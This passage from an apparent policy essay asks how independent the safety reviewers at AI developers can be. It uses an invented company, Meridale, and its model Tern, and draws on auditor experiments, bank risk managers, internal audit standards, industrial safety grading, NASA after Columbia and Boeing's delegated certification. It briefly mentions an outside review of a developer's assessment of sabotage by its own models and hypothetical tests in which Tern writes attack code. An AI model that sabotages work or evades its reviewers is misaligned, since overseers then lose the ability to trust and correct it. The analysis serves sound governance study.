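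The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from breaking the financial tie between factory and auditor. The researchers introduced their changes as one package because they had too few factories to test each change separately, and they expected some of the changes to fail alone. Auditors could have simply kept the extra money if the higher fee had been the only change. If checks by engineers had been the only change, auditors would still have profited from a reputation for leniency, because the factories would still have hired them. Two results hint at the separate effects of the accuracy bonus and the checks. Reported pollution at factories on the new terms rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, though it began for all of them at the same time, so something else may have caused the rise. Auditors also became more accurate at factories on the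 old terms after engineers had recently checked their work, but the researchers call this evidence tentative.

Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that Gujarat later revised its scheme in response to the study. India's national audit rules of 2025 adopt part of the design. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules assign auditors at random and bar anyone with financial, family or consulting ties to a project. However, Mongabay India notes that companies can also hire certified auditors for their own compliance work, and that the rules leave payment to later government guidelines. Gujarat's old scheme gives a reason to worry about that gap. It limited audit firms to three consecutive years at the same factory, much as financial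 auditors must rotate their lead partners, and threatened to decertify auditors who filed false reports, but the regulator still found the reports useless for enforcement.

Meridale's head of safety, like the Gujarat auditors, examines an organisation that can replace her. She is more exposed in one way, because an audit firm can lose a client and keep the others, while she has a single employer. But she would find it harder to invent a result, because her testers ran the experiments and the logs remain. Meridale could copy the repeat checks fairly easily by having an outside laboratory rerun a random fifth of Tern's tests without telling the safety department which ones. Random assignment and central payment would be much harder to copy for a permanent employee, because they would require something like a pool of reviewers who worked for a separate body and served several AI companies in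 turn.

Distance from sales may also improve reviewers' judgement, even when they share an employer with the people they review. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of a credit rating agency, a type of firm that issuers of bonds and other debt commonly pay to grade that debt. The agency's surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. However, staff were not randomly assigned to the teams, so the surveillance team may have had better analysts or better information.

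### Biased beliefs and suppressed reports

A reviewer can reach a convenient conclusion and believe it, unlike a Gujarat auditor who knowingly made up a reading. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals often fail to notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) then tested whether people can put a partisan role aside when they have a reason to.

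In one experiment, 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company in each case had hired them, and half that they worked for an investor considering putting money into it. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The gap is modest, but the auditors had reason to be on their guard against bias. All had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form had "bias" in its title. The experiment does not show whether the auditors believed their answers.

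Two more experiments tested that directly, each with 112 paid volunteers. Groups of four played a buyer, a seller and an agent advising each side in the sale of a company, and all four read the same information about it. After advising their clients, the agents gave an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued it at $14 million, and an agent who came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3. In one experiment, the sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. In the other, where every agent received the same fee for advising, the averages were $16.5 million and $11.3 million. The agents could only lose money by slanting these estimates, so they probably believed them.

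The agents also underestimated how biased they were. The buyers' agents who had valued the company at $9.8 million thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates were on average $4.2 million below the professors' figure. Agents were also overconfident about their accuracy. In the experiment with the flat fee, 57% bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were right.

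Neither changing the agents' pay scheme nor letting them get to know their clients first made a significant difference to their private estimates. This does not show that the shares held by Meridale's head of safety are harmless. Each experiment spread 56 agents over six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and a few dollars is a poor stand-in for shares worth three years' salary. The experiments do suggest that taking the shares away would not be enough, because agents on a flat fee still came to see the company as their client did. Meridale's testers, who spend their days trying to make Tern misbehave, could also come to overrate the danger, just as the buyers' agents undervalued the company.

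Biased beliefs and suppressed reports need different remedies. Suppose a tester at Meridale finds that Tern writes working attack code in a fifth of attempts, but reports a tenth because he is afraid of the product head. He knows the right number, so he might report it if he were protected from dismissal or had a confidential channel to the board. Now suppose the head of safety has watched the filter improve all winter and sincerely thinks its remaining failures are minor. Protecting her from punishment wouldn't change her report, because she already says what she believes. As with any self-review, someone else has to judge how serious the failures are.

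Moore and colleagues similarly argue that the tougher criminal penalties for accounting fraud in the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 can deter lying but do little about errors that auditors cannot see. Asking reviewers to declare their own bias would also work badly if they underestimate it as much as the agents did. Some of the accountants had to work out the correct treatment before saying whether they accepted the company's version, but this did not significantly reduce the effect of who had hired them.

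The Gujarat results give more reason for hope about incentives, partly because the auditors there reported a quantity that somebody else could measure again. Much of a safety review can be checked the same way, and an independent rerun would catch a wrong number whether the tester had lied or fooled himself. But deciding whether a filter that misses half of dangerous requests is good enough for vetted customers is more like valuing the company in the experiment. A second team could rerun every test, get the same numbers and still disagree with the head of safety about what Meridale should do.

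### Internal auditors who report to the board

Salaried reviewers often say that managers press them to change their findings. For *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed nearly 500 heads of internal audit in North America. Some 55% said they had been told at least once to leave out or alter an important finding, and 49% said they had been told to keep away from a high-risk area. Boeing engineers who check aircraft designs on the US regulator's behalf have also reported undue pressure in surveys. The audit figures rely on memory, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. They also don't show how many auditors gave in, or how often the manager had a fair objection to a weak finding. Still, they suggest that pressure on internal reviewers is not rare, and most heads of internal audit have more formal protection than Meridale's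 head of safety.

The usual remedy is to have the reviewer report to directors instead of managers. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) tested this on 172 experienced internal auditors in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*. The auditors saw more personal threats in reporting a high risk of fraud to the board's audit committee than to management, and those who reported to the committee rated the risk lower. Norman and colleagues concluded that the committee can threaten an auditor's independence.

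This is serious evidence against having reviewers report to the board, a reform that many people regard as obvious. The experiment compared the two reporting lines directly, using experienced auditors, whose profession relies most on a line to the board. Their lower ratings to the committee were not necessarily worse, since auditors may exaggerate to managers or take more care with directors. But the auditors also associated the committee with threats to themselves, which is hard to explain as extra care. At the least, a company cannot assume that its reviewers will speak more freely because they report to the board.

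Two explanations are plausible, and they call for different responses. Auditors may expect directors to overreact to a warning, and so want to be very sure before giving one. Meridale could reduce that fear by sending the directors the same test results before every release, whatever they show, so that nobody would see them as an accusation. Alternatively, auditors may expect managers to punish them for going over their heads. If so, reporting to the board is dangerous for an auditor as long as managers control her pay, her staff and her next job in the company. Safety staff at AI companies have reason to take that possibility seriously, since OpenAI has dismissed safety researchers in disputed circumstances.

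Fraud may also be a special case. Someone who rates fraud risk as high is hinting that a colleague could be a criminal, while reporting that Tern's filter leaks implies only that the product needs work. I expect the fear to be weaker when someone reports an early test result and stronger when they complain that the chief executive ignored one.

Another experiment also casts doubt on how much a good relationship with directors affects auditors' willingness to report problems. Stewart, de Zwaan and Subramaniam (2009), in *Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management*, asked 117 internal auditors how willing they were to report problems to the audit committee. Involvement in the company's risk management affected their willingness, but a strong relationship with the committee did not. This gives Meridale another reason to move the filter's engineers out of the safety department.

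### Risk managers at banks

All of these experiments measured reports or estimates, and only the one in Gujarat also measured the consequences. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied losses in an industry where the reviewers are salaried employees. Their sample was 72 listed US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From public filings, they built a yearly index of how much standing each company gave its risk managers and how well its board oversaw risk. They compared the index mainly with tail risk, defined as the average fall in a company's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

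Companies that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher returns during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Over the period from 1995 to 2010, a higher score was also linked to lower tail risk the next year, including when Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for lasting differences between companies.

Strong risk managers may have held the traders back. But a cautious bank might both avoid dangerous loans and hire strong risk managers, in which case its caution would explain both the hiring and its safety. Some of the evidence fits this second explanation. Companies with high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other companies, as if each had a fixed attitude to risk. Other evidence suggests that companies adopted strong risk management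 because they needed it, since those whose chief executives' pay encouraged risk-taking tended to have higher risk management scores.

Allowing for lasting differences between banks is not enough, because a bank's attitude to risk can also change. After a frightening year, a bank might both cut its risks and promote its risk officer. In an appendix, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) therefore related changes in the index to later changes in tail risk. The estimate was as large as in their comparison of levels, but much less certain. They also used statistical methods meant to isolate the effect of risk management, and concluded that shifts in the banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole pattern. They accept that risk management and risk appetite probably both matter, and that it is very difficult to separate their effects.

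The index also doesn't isolate independence. It combines the importance of the risk officer with the quality of the board's oversight, so it cannot show whether a senior officer who answers to the chief executive does worse than a junior one who answers to directors. Ellul and Yerramilli compare their results with a study of mortgage lenders by Keys and colleagues, which measured the risk manager's power by his share of the pay of the five highest-paid executives. Fewer of a lender's mortgages defaulted when that share was larger. A head of safety on a high salary has more to lose by annoying the chief executive, but the salary may also be a sign that people in the company listen to her.

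Of these groups, bank risk managers are the most similar to AI safety staff, because they work inside the company and have to restrain colleagues who earn more by taking risks. But tail risk measures losses to a bank's own shareholders, while much of the harm from a model like Tern would fall on people outside the company.

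## Can a reviewer who reports to the product decision-maker count as independent?

At Meridale the chief executive approves every release, and the head of safety reports to him. The case against calling her independent has three premises: he gains from a release, he controls her career, and that kind of control affects what people conclude or report. If all three are true, her review is least reliable when he badly wants to launch and the evidence is open to dispute, which is also when Meridale most needs a sound review.

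### Testing the premises

A decision-maker usually gains from a release, but not always. Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, imagines a head of research who plays down a new model's risks to the board because deploying it would help his career. But he notes that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. A chief executive who remembers that has a selfish reason to listen to his safety staff. However, Bard's mistakes were immediate, public and obviously Google's. If someone uses Tern in August to break into a dentist's router, probably nobody will trace the attack to Tern, and Meridale will have had the revenue since March. The assumption that a decision-maker gains from a release is therefore stronger for harm that reaches strangers months later than for faults that would embarrass the company within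 days.

The chief executive has partial control over the head of safety. He decides her bonus and can dismiss her, but people with her skills are scarce, so she could probably find another job, and customers might ask why Meridale had dismissed its head of safety just before a launch. He can also use less visible methods, such as giving her testers' computing time to another team, leaving her out of the meeting about the launch date, or hiring someone to manage her. He wouldn't have to explain any of these to an outsider.

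The studies of auditors only partly support the premise that people respond to such control. The Gujarat experiment changed more than who chose and paid the auditors, so its results may not be due to that change alone. The company-sale experiments suggest that a reviewer may come to share the launch team's optimism no matter who sets her pay.

If reporting to the product decision-maker made a reviewer even moderately less willing to object, her clearances would become less reliable and her objections more reliable. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of every 100 models have a serious flaw. An independent reviewer objects to 18 of those 20 and, by mistake, to 8 of the 80 sound models. She clears 74 models, of which 2 are flawed, or about 3%. A reviewer who is afraid of her boss holds back her less certain objections, so she objects to only 10 flawed models and 2 sound ones. She clears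 88 models, of which 10 are flawed, or about 11%. But 10 of her 12 objections are correct (83%), compared with 18 of the independent reviewer's 26 (69%).

Because the head of safety owns shares, outsiders already had reason to trust her warnings more than her clearances. The chief executive has reason to do the same, because he has power over her. If she tells him Tern is safe, he can't be sure she would have told him if it weren't.

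### The case for keeping reviewers close

There are also good reasons to put reviewers near the people they review. In a report on evaluators of US government programmes, the Congressional Research Service (2010) noted that opinions differ on when independence is necessary and when it may be counterproductive.

One reason to place a reviewer in the product team is that she can influence designs early. Suppose a safety engineer sits with the team in October, when it is choosing a design for Tern's filter. She sees that the design checks each request separately, which would let a user split a dangerous task into harmless-looking pieces, and she persuades her colleagues to change it that afternoon. A separate department might not discover the flaw until January, when fixing it would delay the launch by weeks.

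A reviewer embedded in the product team may also be better informed. Engineers may tell a colleague about a shortcut that they would never mention to an inspector. Schuett expects senior researchers to find internal auditors annoying and bureaucratic, and perhaps to oppose them if they fear the auditors will find flaws in their work. An embedded reviewer also learns undocumented things, such as which warnings the team routinely ignores.

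The last argument for having the reviewer report to the product head is that they share responsibility. A product head who has to answer for safety can't treat it as another department's problem. A reviewer who is blamed only for accidents has a reason to object too often, but one who shares the product head's targets also has a reason to avoid needless delays.

The first of these reasons supports starting the review early, which a separate department can also do. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), a US government guide to computer-controlled mining machinery, recommends a preliminary assessment before or during development, so that problems don't force expensive rework at the end. Those who carry it out should be as independent as those who assess the finished machine. Intertek (2026) also advises companies to plan for independence from the start, though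 it sells such assessments and so benefits from the advice.

Separate reviewers don't have to relieve the product team of responsibility. Sammarco and Fries leave the equipment's supplier responsible for resolving every problem the assessor raises. Separate review can cause needless delay, but giving reviewers a right to a written answer would cause less of it than giving them a veto.

The point about information is harder to answer. Meridale can let a separate reviewer read every log and attend every meeting, but it can't make engineers confide in her. Its best option is probably to employ advisers inside the product team and a separate reviewer to judge the result. That costs more, and the reviewer will still sometimes miss what the advisers know.

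### Doesn't everyone report to the chief executive?

A defender of Meridale's arrangement could object that no other employee would be more independent. Every reporting line in the company leads to the chief executive, and the directors above him hired him to sell AI models. If reporting to him disqualifies the head of safety, it also disqualifies every other employee.

Independence is a matter of degree, and it depends partly on where the reporting lines of the reviewer and the product team meet. The most junior person with authority over both can settle disputes between them and can punish the reviewer on the team's behalf. If the reviewer works in the product department, that person is the product head, who can overrule her informally without anyone above him knowing. If she works in another department, he has to persuade the chief executive with the reviewer present, and the chief executive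 also has to think about lawsuits and the company's other products.

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) list situations that may impair an audit team's independence. One is auditing an activity run by the executive to whom the head of audit reports. The Standards give the example of a head of audit who reports to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury, which also reports to that officer.

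The rule exempts reporting to a chief executive. That makes sense when the chief executive is far from the activity being audited, but Meridale's chief executive makes the release decisions himself, so he would be settling a dispute he is part of.

Some kinds of supervision threaten independence much less than others. Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside the public bodies that house them, so they face the same objection. The Association of Inspectors General's *Position Paper on Independence* (2025) distinguishes nominal supervision, such as requiring an inspector's office to follow the body's ordinary personnel procedures, from interference. Interference includes influencing what the inspector examines, the scope and timing of the work, the report's content, or what happens to the findings. On this view, Meridale's chief executive could approve the head of safety's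 holidays without compromising her independence, but his office should not have written the summary of her dispute with him that the board read.

### Two reporting lines

The head of internal audit has two reporting lines. The functional line runs to the board, which approves the team's mandate, plan and budget. The administrative line, for daily matters, usually runs to a manager. The Institute of Internal Auditors recommends that this manager be the chief executive, because reporting at that level gives the head of audit access to senior managers and enough standing to challenge them. Bank supervisors and data protection law use versions of the same split.

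Under the 2024 standards, the board authorises the appointment and removal of the head of audit. The board should meet the head of audit without management present at least once a year, and the institute considers quarterly meetings a leading practice. The head of audit must confirm to the board every year that the team is independent and report any incident that may have impaired that independence, such as a manager pressing an auditor to change a finding.

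The standards also limit self-review. If the head of audit temporarily runs another activity, an independent third party must provide assurance over it during the assignment and for the following twelve months.

The split is weakest on pay. The board only gives senior managers "input" on the head of audit's performance and pay, so the chief executive can still cut a bonus after an unwelcome report. The board and management can also agree with the head of audit that one of the conditions is unnecessary, as long as they record their reasons and what will make up for its absence. A company that copied the standards word for word would leave much power with the person under review. It could easily reduce that power by having the board set the reviewer's pay.

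A second reporting line does not guarantee that a reviewer will be frank, as the experiment on fraud ratings showed. But without a line to the board, a reviewer who wants to report the chief executive's conduct has nobody in the company to report it to.

### Proposals for AI developers

In 2023, Schuett proposed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks) should set up internal audit teams. Public information at the time suggested that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not have them. In a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 86% agreed that such companies should have them.

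His proposed team would not decide whether to release a model. A chief risk officer would tell the board how large the risks are, and the head of audit would tell it how much to trust that account. At Meridale, the head of audit would ask whether the tests run by the head of safety could have found the router attack, and whether anyone had pressed her to change her report. The audit team might repeat a risk calculation, or ask an engineer to break a safety policy and see whether anyone noticed. It could also give worried employees someone to approach outside the management chain.

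Schuett would start with a head of audit and two full-time staff, growing to between three and five staff over two years. A typical investigation would take two people two to four weeks. He acknowledges that an audit team adds friction and could delay a launch by weeks or months. Studies in other industries link internal audit to better financial performance and fraud prevention, but not to the benefits he hopes for at AI companies. He also doubts that anyone has all the skills the job requires, since an auditor from a bank might not grasp what is at stake and an AI specialist might not know how to audit.

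*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to staff an internal audit team. A company can hire its own auditors, contract the work out, or share it between an internal head of audit and outside specialists. The table gives the paper's ratings of the risk on each of four points, which are judgements because there are no audit teams at AI companies to compare.

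| Staffing | Risk to independence | Risk of lacking expertise | Risk to secret information | Risk on cost and flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium. The structure can be sound, but outsiders may not believe the findings. | Medium. The company has AI experts but may have to learn how to audit. | Low. Nothing leaves the company's secure systems. | Medium. The team is expensive and slow to build, but can change tasks quickly. |
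| Shared | Low. Outsiders take part in the most important audits. | Low. It combines inside knowledge with outside specialists. | Medium. Insiders can keep the most sensitive material to themselves. | Low. The company brings in specialists only when it needs them. |
| Outsourced | Low, unless the firm also wants to sell the company other services. | Medium. The firm knows how to audit but not how this company works. | High. Outsiders either see secrets or do a limited audit. | Medium. The firm can start quickly, but may be expensive and needs supervision. |

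Gomez and colleagues favour keeping an internal head of audit who can bring in specialists. A company can also change its arrangement later, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from outsourced to shared to largely in-house auditing between 2018 and 2024.

The shared option has a weakness that the ratings may not fully reflect. Gomez and colleagues illustrate it with a review by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, and relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about a detailed list of assumptions instead of inspecting the sensitive evidence behind them. This protects secrets but leaves the outsider depending on the company's account. An outsider reviewing Tern on those terms could point out a gap in Meridale's reasoning, but if Meridale's answers left out the fact that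 half the dangerous requests got past the filter, the outsider would have no direct way to discover it.

In-house auditing has a different problem. A company needs auditors who understand its safeguards, so it will be tempted to recruit the people who built them. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before such people audit their old work. If Meridale moved one of its filter engineers to the audit team, he could examine the company's password controls immediately, but someone else would have to examine the filter until the cooling-off period ended.

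Audits may also be too slow. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, while Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. An annual audit of Meridale's release procedure might come three launches too late. A faster method, which gives limited assurance on a narrow question, takes six to eight weeks, and Meridale had only seven weeks between the end of Tern's training and its launch. An audit team can show the board whether the release process works, but for most launches the company will still need a reviewer who can answer before launch.

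### How engineers grade independence by risk

Engineers who build safety equipment don't require the same independence for every review. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep machinery safe, such as an emergency shutdown at a chemical plant. Each safety function gets a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, according to how reliable it has to be. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* gives the limits for functions that a plant needs less than once a year. A function may fail between one time in 10 and one time in 100 at level 1, and between one time in 10,000 and one time in 100,000 at level 4.

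The assessor has to be more independent as the level rises. According to the standard's table, which Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces, an independent person is enough at levels 1 and 2, though an independent department is preferable at level 2. Level 3 requires at least an independent department, and preferably an independent organisation. Level 4 requires an independent organisation. Sammarco and Fries define an independent person as someone who has no part in the work under assessment and no direct responsibility for it, and an independent department as one that is separate from the departments that do the work.

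An independent organisation has separate management and other resources, but it does not have to be another company. According to an IEC answer in Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, a skilled internal unit may qualify if it is separate enough, while some companies may have to look outside even for an independent person because they have nobody suitable on staff. Meridale could be one of them, because few people understand Tern's filter without having worked on it.

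Carmakers use an adaptation of this standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), also known as ISO 26262. It grades a hazard by how severe it is, how often people are exposed to it and whether the driver can control it. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry's association, notes that most contracts with suppliers of car electronics call for compliance. The trade site 42how summarises its four levels of independence, numbered I0 to I3:

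- At I0, a review is advisable, and a different person should do it if it takes place.
- At I1, a different person should do the review.
- At I2, the reviewer should come from another team and not have the same direct superior.
- At I3, the reviewer should come from another department or organisation that is independent in management, resources and authority over release.

I2 is a simple version of the lowest-shared-superior test. I3 adds that the reviewer's department should not depend on the product department for its budget or share that department's power to approve the product. A reviewer could have her own manager and still be unable to work if the product team controlled her computing time.

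These grades come from experience, not controlled comparisons. Sammarco and Fries describe safety standards as built on expertise and on lessons from deaths, injuries and near misses. The grades also depend on engineers specifying roughly how reliable a safeguard must be, which is hard when the danger is a person looking for ways around it. Still, Sammarco and Fries list complexity, new technology, little experience with similar designs and no record of past service among the factors relevant to choosing the degree of independence, and most of these apply to a newly trained AI model.

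An AI company could therefore let a colleague check a small update and require a separate department to review a model with new capabilities. It could require a unit with its own management and budget, or an outside organisation, to review a model close to the most serious danger threshold in the company's safety framework. But whoever sets the grade can weaken the review by choosing a low one. Sammarco and Fries have the assessor check the declared grade as well as the equipment, and an AI company would need a similar rule.

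### Four organisation charts for Meridale

Suppose Meridale's product engineers built Tern's filter, so the head of safety is not reviewing her own department's work. The charts differ only in her place in the company. In each one, she finds that the filter misses half of the dangerous requests, and she recommends a five-week delay.

The reviewer reports to the product head, who has promised Tern to customers for 1 March and reads her draft before anyone else. He can ask her to describe the filter's misses as "within expectations", or he can tell the chief executive that testing went well. She is independent of the engineers who wrote the filter, but their team leader also reports to the product head. If the chief executive left release decisions to him, the reviewer would be reporting directly to the product decision-maker.

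If the reviewer reports to the research head, she has a fair chance of criticising the filter but a poor chance of criticising the model, Tern. The product head can no longer edit her report, and the research head may be happy to pass on criticism of another department's filter. He will probably be less happy if she finds fault with how his staff trained Tern, and he controls the computing time she would need to prove it.

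A reviewer who reports to the chief executive can review both departments without working for either, and both sides are present when he hears a dispute. This is a real improvement, and it may be enough when he hasn't yet made up his mind. But once he has decided on 1 March and overruled her, she can appeal only to him.

A reviewer can report to the chief executive and also have a line to the board. The directors appoint her, approve her budget and meet her regularly without him, while he manages her day to day. He can still release Tern against her advice, but she can tell the directors about it in February, in her own words, and he can't dismiss her for it. If he sets her bonus, he keeps some influence over what she tells them.

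| Test | Under the product head | Under the research head | Under the chief executive | With a line to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles her dispute with the product team? | Product head | Chief executive | Chief executive | Chief executive, unless she goes to the board |
| IEC 61508 grade for reviewing the filter | Independent person | Independent department | Independent department | Possibly an independent organisation, if her unit has its own management and resources |
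| ISO 26262 level for reviewing the filter | I1 | I2 | I2 | I3, if the board protects her budget |
| Does she have the internal auditors' functional line to the board? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Is she independent of the research head when she reviews Tern's training? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is she independent of the chief executive when she reviews his decision to release? | No | No | No | Mostly, if the board also sets her pay |

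The second and third charts do not reach I3 on a strict reading, because the chief executive approves releases and also controls the reviewer's budget, directly or through the research head. The third chart might qualify if the chief executive took no part in releases.

A reviewer who reports to the product head can still do a lot of useful work. She can improve the filter's design, look for bugs, and run tests that others can repeat. She can keep an accurate record of what the team knew and when. If she objects to a launch despite the risk to her career, the directors should want to hear about it. But she should not be the one to tell customers or the public that the filter is good enough, or to decide whether the chief executive followed the company's safety framework.

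## How do aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power protect reviewers from schedule and cost?

NASA, Boeing and the companies that run nuclear power plants use their own employees to check safety-critical work. Those employees are in a position much like that of Meridale's head of safety, because their employer also has a launch date, a delivery target or a construction budget to meet. US rules are meant to protect them from that pressure, but the results have been mixed.

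### Columbia and NASA's technical authority

On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers never obtained any.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam strike. It found that the Shuttle programme funded the safety staff who checked it, so the managers they were supposed to challenge could limit their checks. The programme itself was short of money. Warwick, covering the Board's report for FlightGlobal, noted that the Shuttle's budget and workforce had shrunk by 40% in the 1990s. A later NASA review applied the Board's lesson to the whole agency and called for systematic checks and balances.

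The Board recommended an independent technical authority. According to the text in Spaceflight Now, only this authority could grant waivers, which permit departures from a technical standard. It would also run the hazard reporting system, verify that a shuttle was ready to launch, and decide which events counted as anomalies. How an event is classified strongly affects whether anyone investigates it. Foam had come off on earlier flights, for example, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

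The Board wanted NASA headquarters to fund the authority directly. According to NASA, the Board also wanted the authority to have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. Board member Stephen Turcotte explained, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

NASA (2013) traces its present technical authority, and its protection of dissent, to the Board's report. Programme and project managers form one chain of command, and the technical authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health form another. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* shows the two chains running separately up to the Administrator, who heads the agency. Suppose a project manager wants to skip a vibration test on a valve to save three weeks, and the engineer with technical authority objects. The question goes to the next person up in each chain. If those two also disagree, it can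 rise as far as the Administrator.

Employees can force a similar review by lodging a formal dissent. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's* defines this as a disagreement that someone considers important enough for higher managers to review and decide, and specifically asks NASA to record and resolve. An objector can therefore lose the argument in a meeting and still have higher managers decide the issue. His reasons are also recorded before the flight, which makes it harder for managers to claim afterwards that nobody warned them.

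In 2018, fifteen years after the Columbia accident, NASA reconsidered the system. After staff commented, it dropped a proposal to narrow the scope of formal technical authority, according to its *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018). It also kept the separate funding, but its *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo* (2018) told officials to work out the minimum set of posts that needed it, look for gaps, and make the route for dissent clearer.

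The separation is also less complete than it looks on the organisation chart. NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, guidance from about 2008, states that nobody should grade their own work. But it lets an engineer with technical authority also manage a project's systems engineering under certain conditions. In some cases the project manager has to agree to the appointment. A small project may not have two people who know the spacecraft well enough to divide the jobs.

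A launch in 2006 shows how the system handles a serious dispute. Before the second shuttle flight after Columbia, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer recommended against launching because foam could still come off parts of the fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and launched anyway. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait on the International Space Station for rescue. The shuttle returned safely. The rules had worked to the extent that Griffin knew who disagreed and why when he accepted the risk. But he also answered for the programme's schedule, as Meridale's chief executive does, and nobody in NASA could overrule him.

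NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions after Columbia without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the reforms made flights safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing the next 22 safely. It had also redesigned parts of the shuttle's external tank, so any improvement may not have come from the reforms.

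### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve American airliners, but it delegates some of the checking, as US law has allowed since the 1920s. Under the current scheme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a manufacturer sets up a unit of employees who approve designs, inspect aircraft and issue certificates on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's unit has over a thousand members.

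The FAA delegates some tasks to Boeing employees. According to a 2024 report by an expert panel, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, an employee performing a delegated task is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. Boeing must give her enough authority and make sure that neither her other duties nor interference from colleagues affects the task. But Boeing still employs and pays her.

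Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, exposed the arrangement's weaknesses. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not switch freely between the MAX and the previous model. This gave Boeing a strong reason to avoid design changes that would require simulator training. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator to respond to MCAS, the flight-control software later involved in both crashes. The pilot found the result "catastrophic", but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

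In November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed more than 520 employees who represented the FAA. Of these, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 80% of that group, roughly 160 people, had experienced it more than once. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of being both the FAA's representative and Boeing's technical expert. When the committee asked about the survey, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97% understood how to report undue pressure. This was a poor answer, because employees can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to do so.

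The survey measured perceptions, so it can't show how many members gave in or whether they approved anything unsafe. Independent reviewers alone would not have prevented the crashes, either. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit, concluded that Boeing's ODA structure did not ensure adequate independence, but also that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an existing model, and the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A perfectly independent reviewer could have followed the same guidance and missed the same problem.

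The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* reports that the audit documented direct pressure, including cases in which Boeing managers pushed for a finding of compliance without leaving enough time for a review. A manager can do this without asking anyone to lie. Meridale's chief executive could apply the same pressure by giving his head of safety four days to read the Tern report.

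Boeing's 787 plant in South Carolina provides better evidence of how reviewers respond to pressure. FAA (2020) alleged that members of two ODA units reported between November 2017 and July 2019 to managers who held no approved ODA position, and that other managers had put undue pressure on members. According to the Anchorage Daily News' *FAA proposes fining Boeing $1.25 million for exerting pressure on safety reps* (2020), these managers included the vice president of 787 operations and the director of delivery. Yet the FAA found that the members had made sure each aircraft was safe before certifying it. Pressure from powerful managers therefore does not always change a reviewer's decision. Unlike Meridale's staff, these members had a regulator that could punish their employer for pressuring them.

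Boeing paid the FAA $1.21 million to settle this case and a related one. For a company of its size, the money mattered much less than its delegated authority. In the FAA's *2021 Signed Interference Settlement Agreement*, Boeing accepted that preventing interference was essential to staying qualified for that authority.

### The 2020 ban on interference

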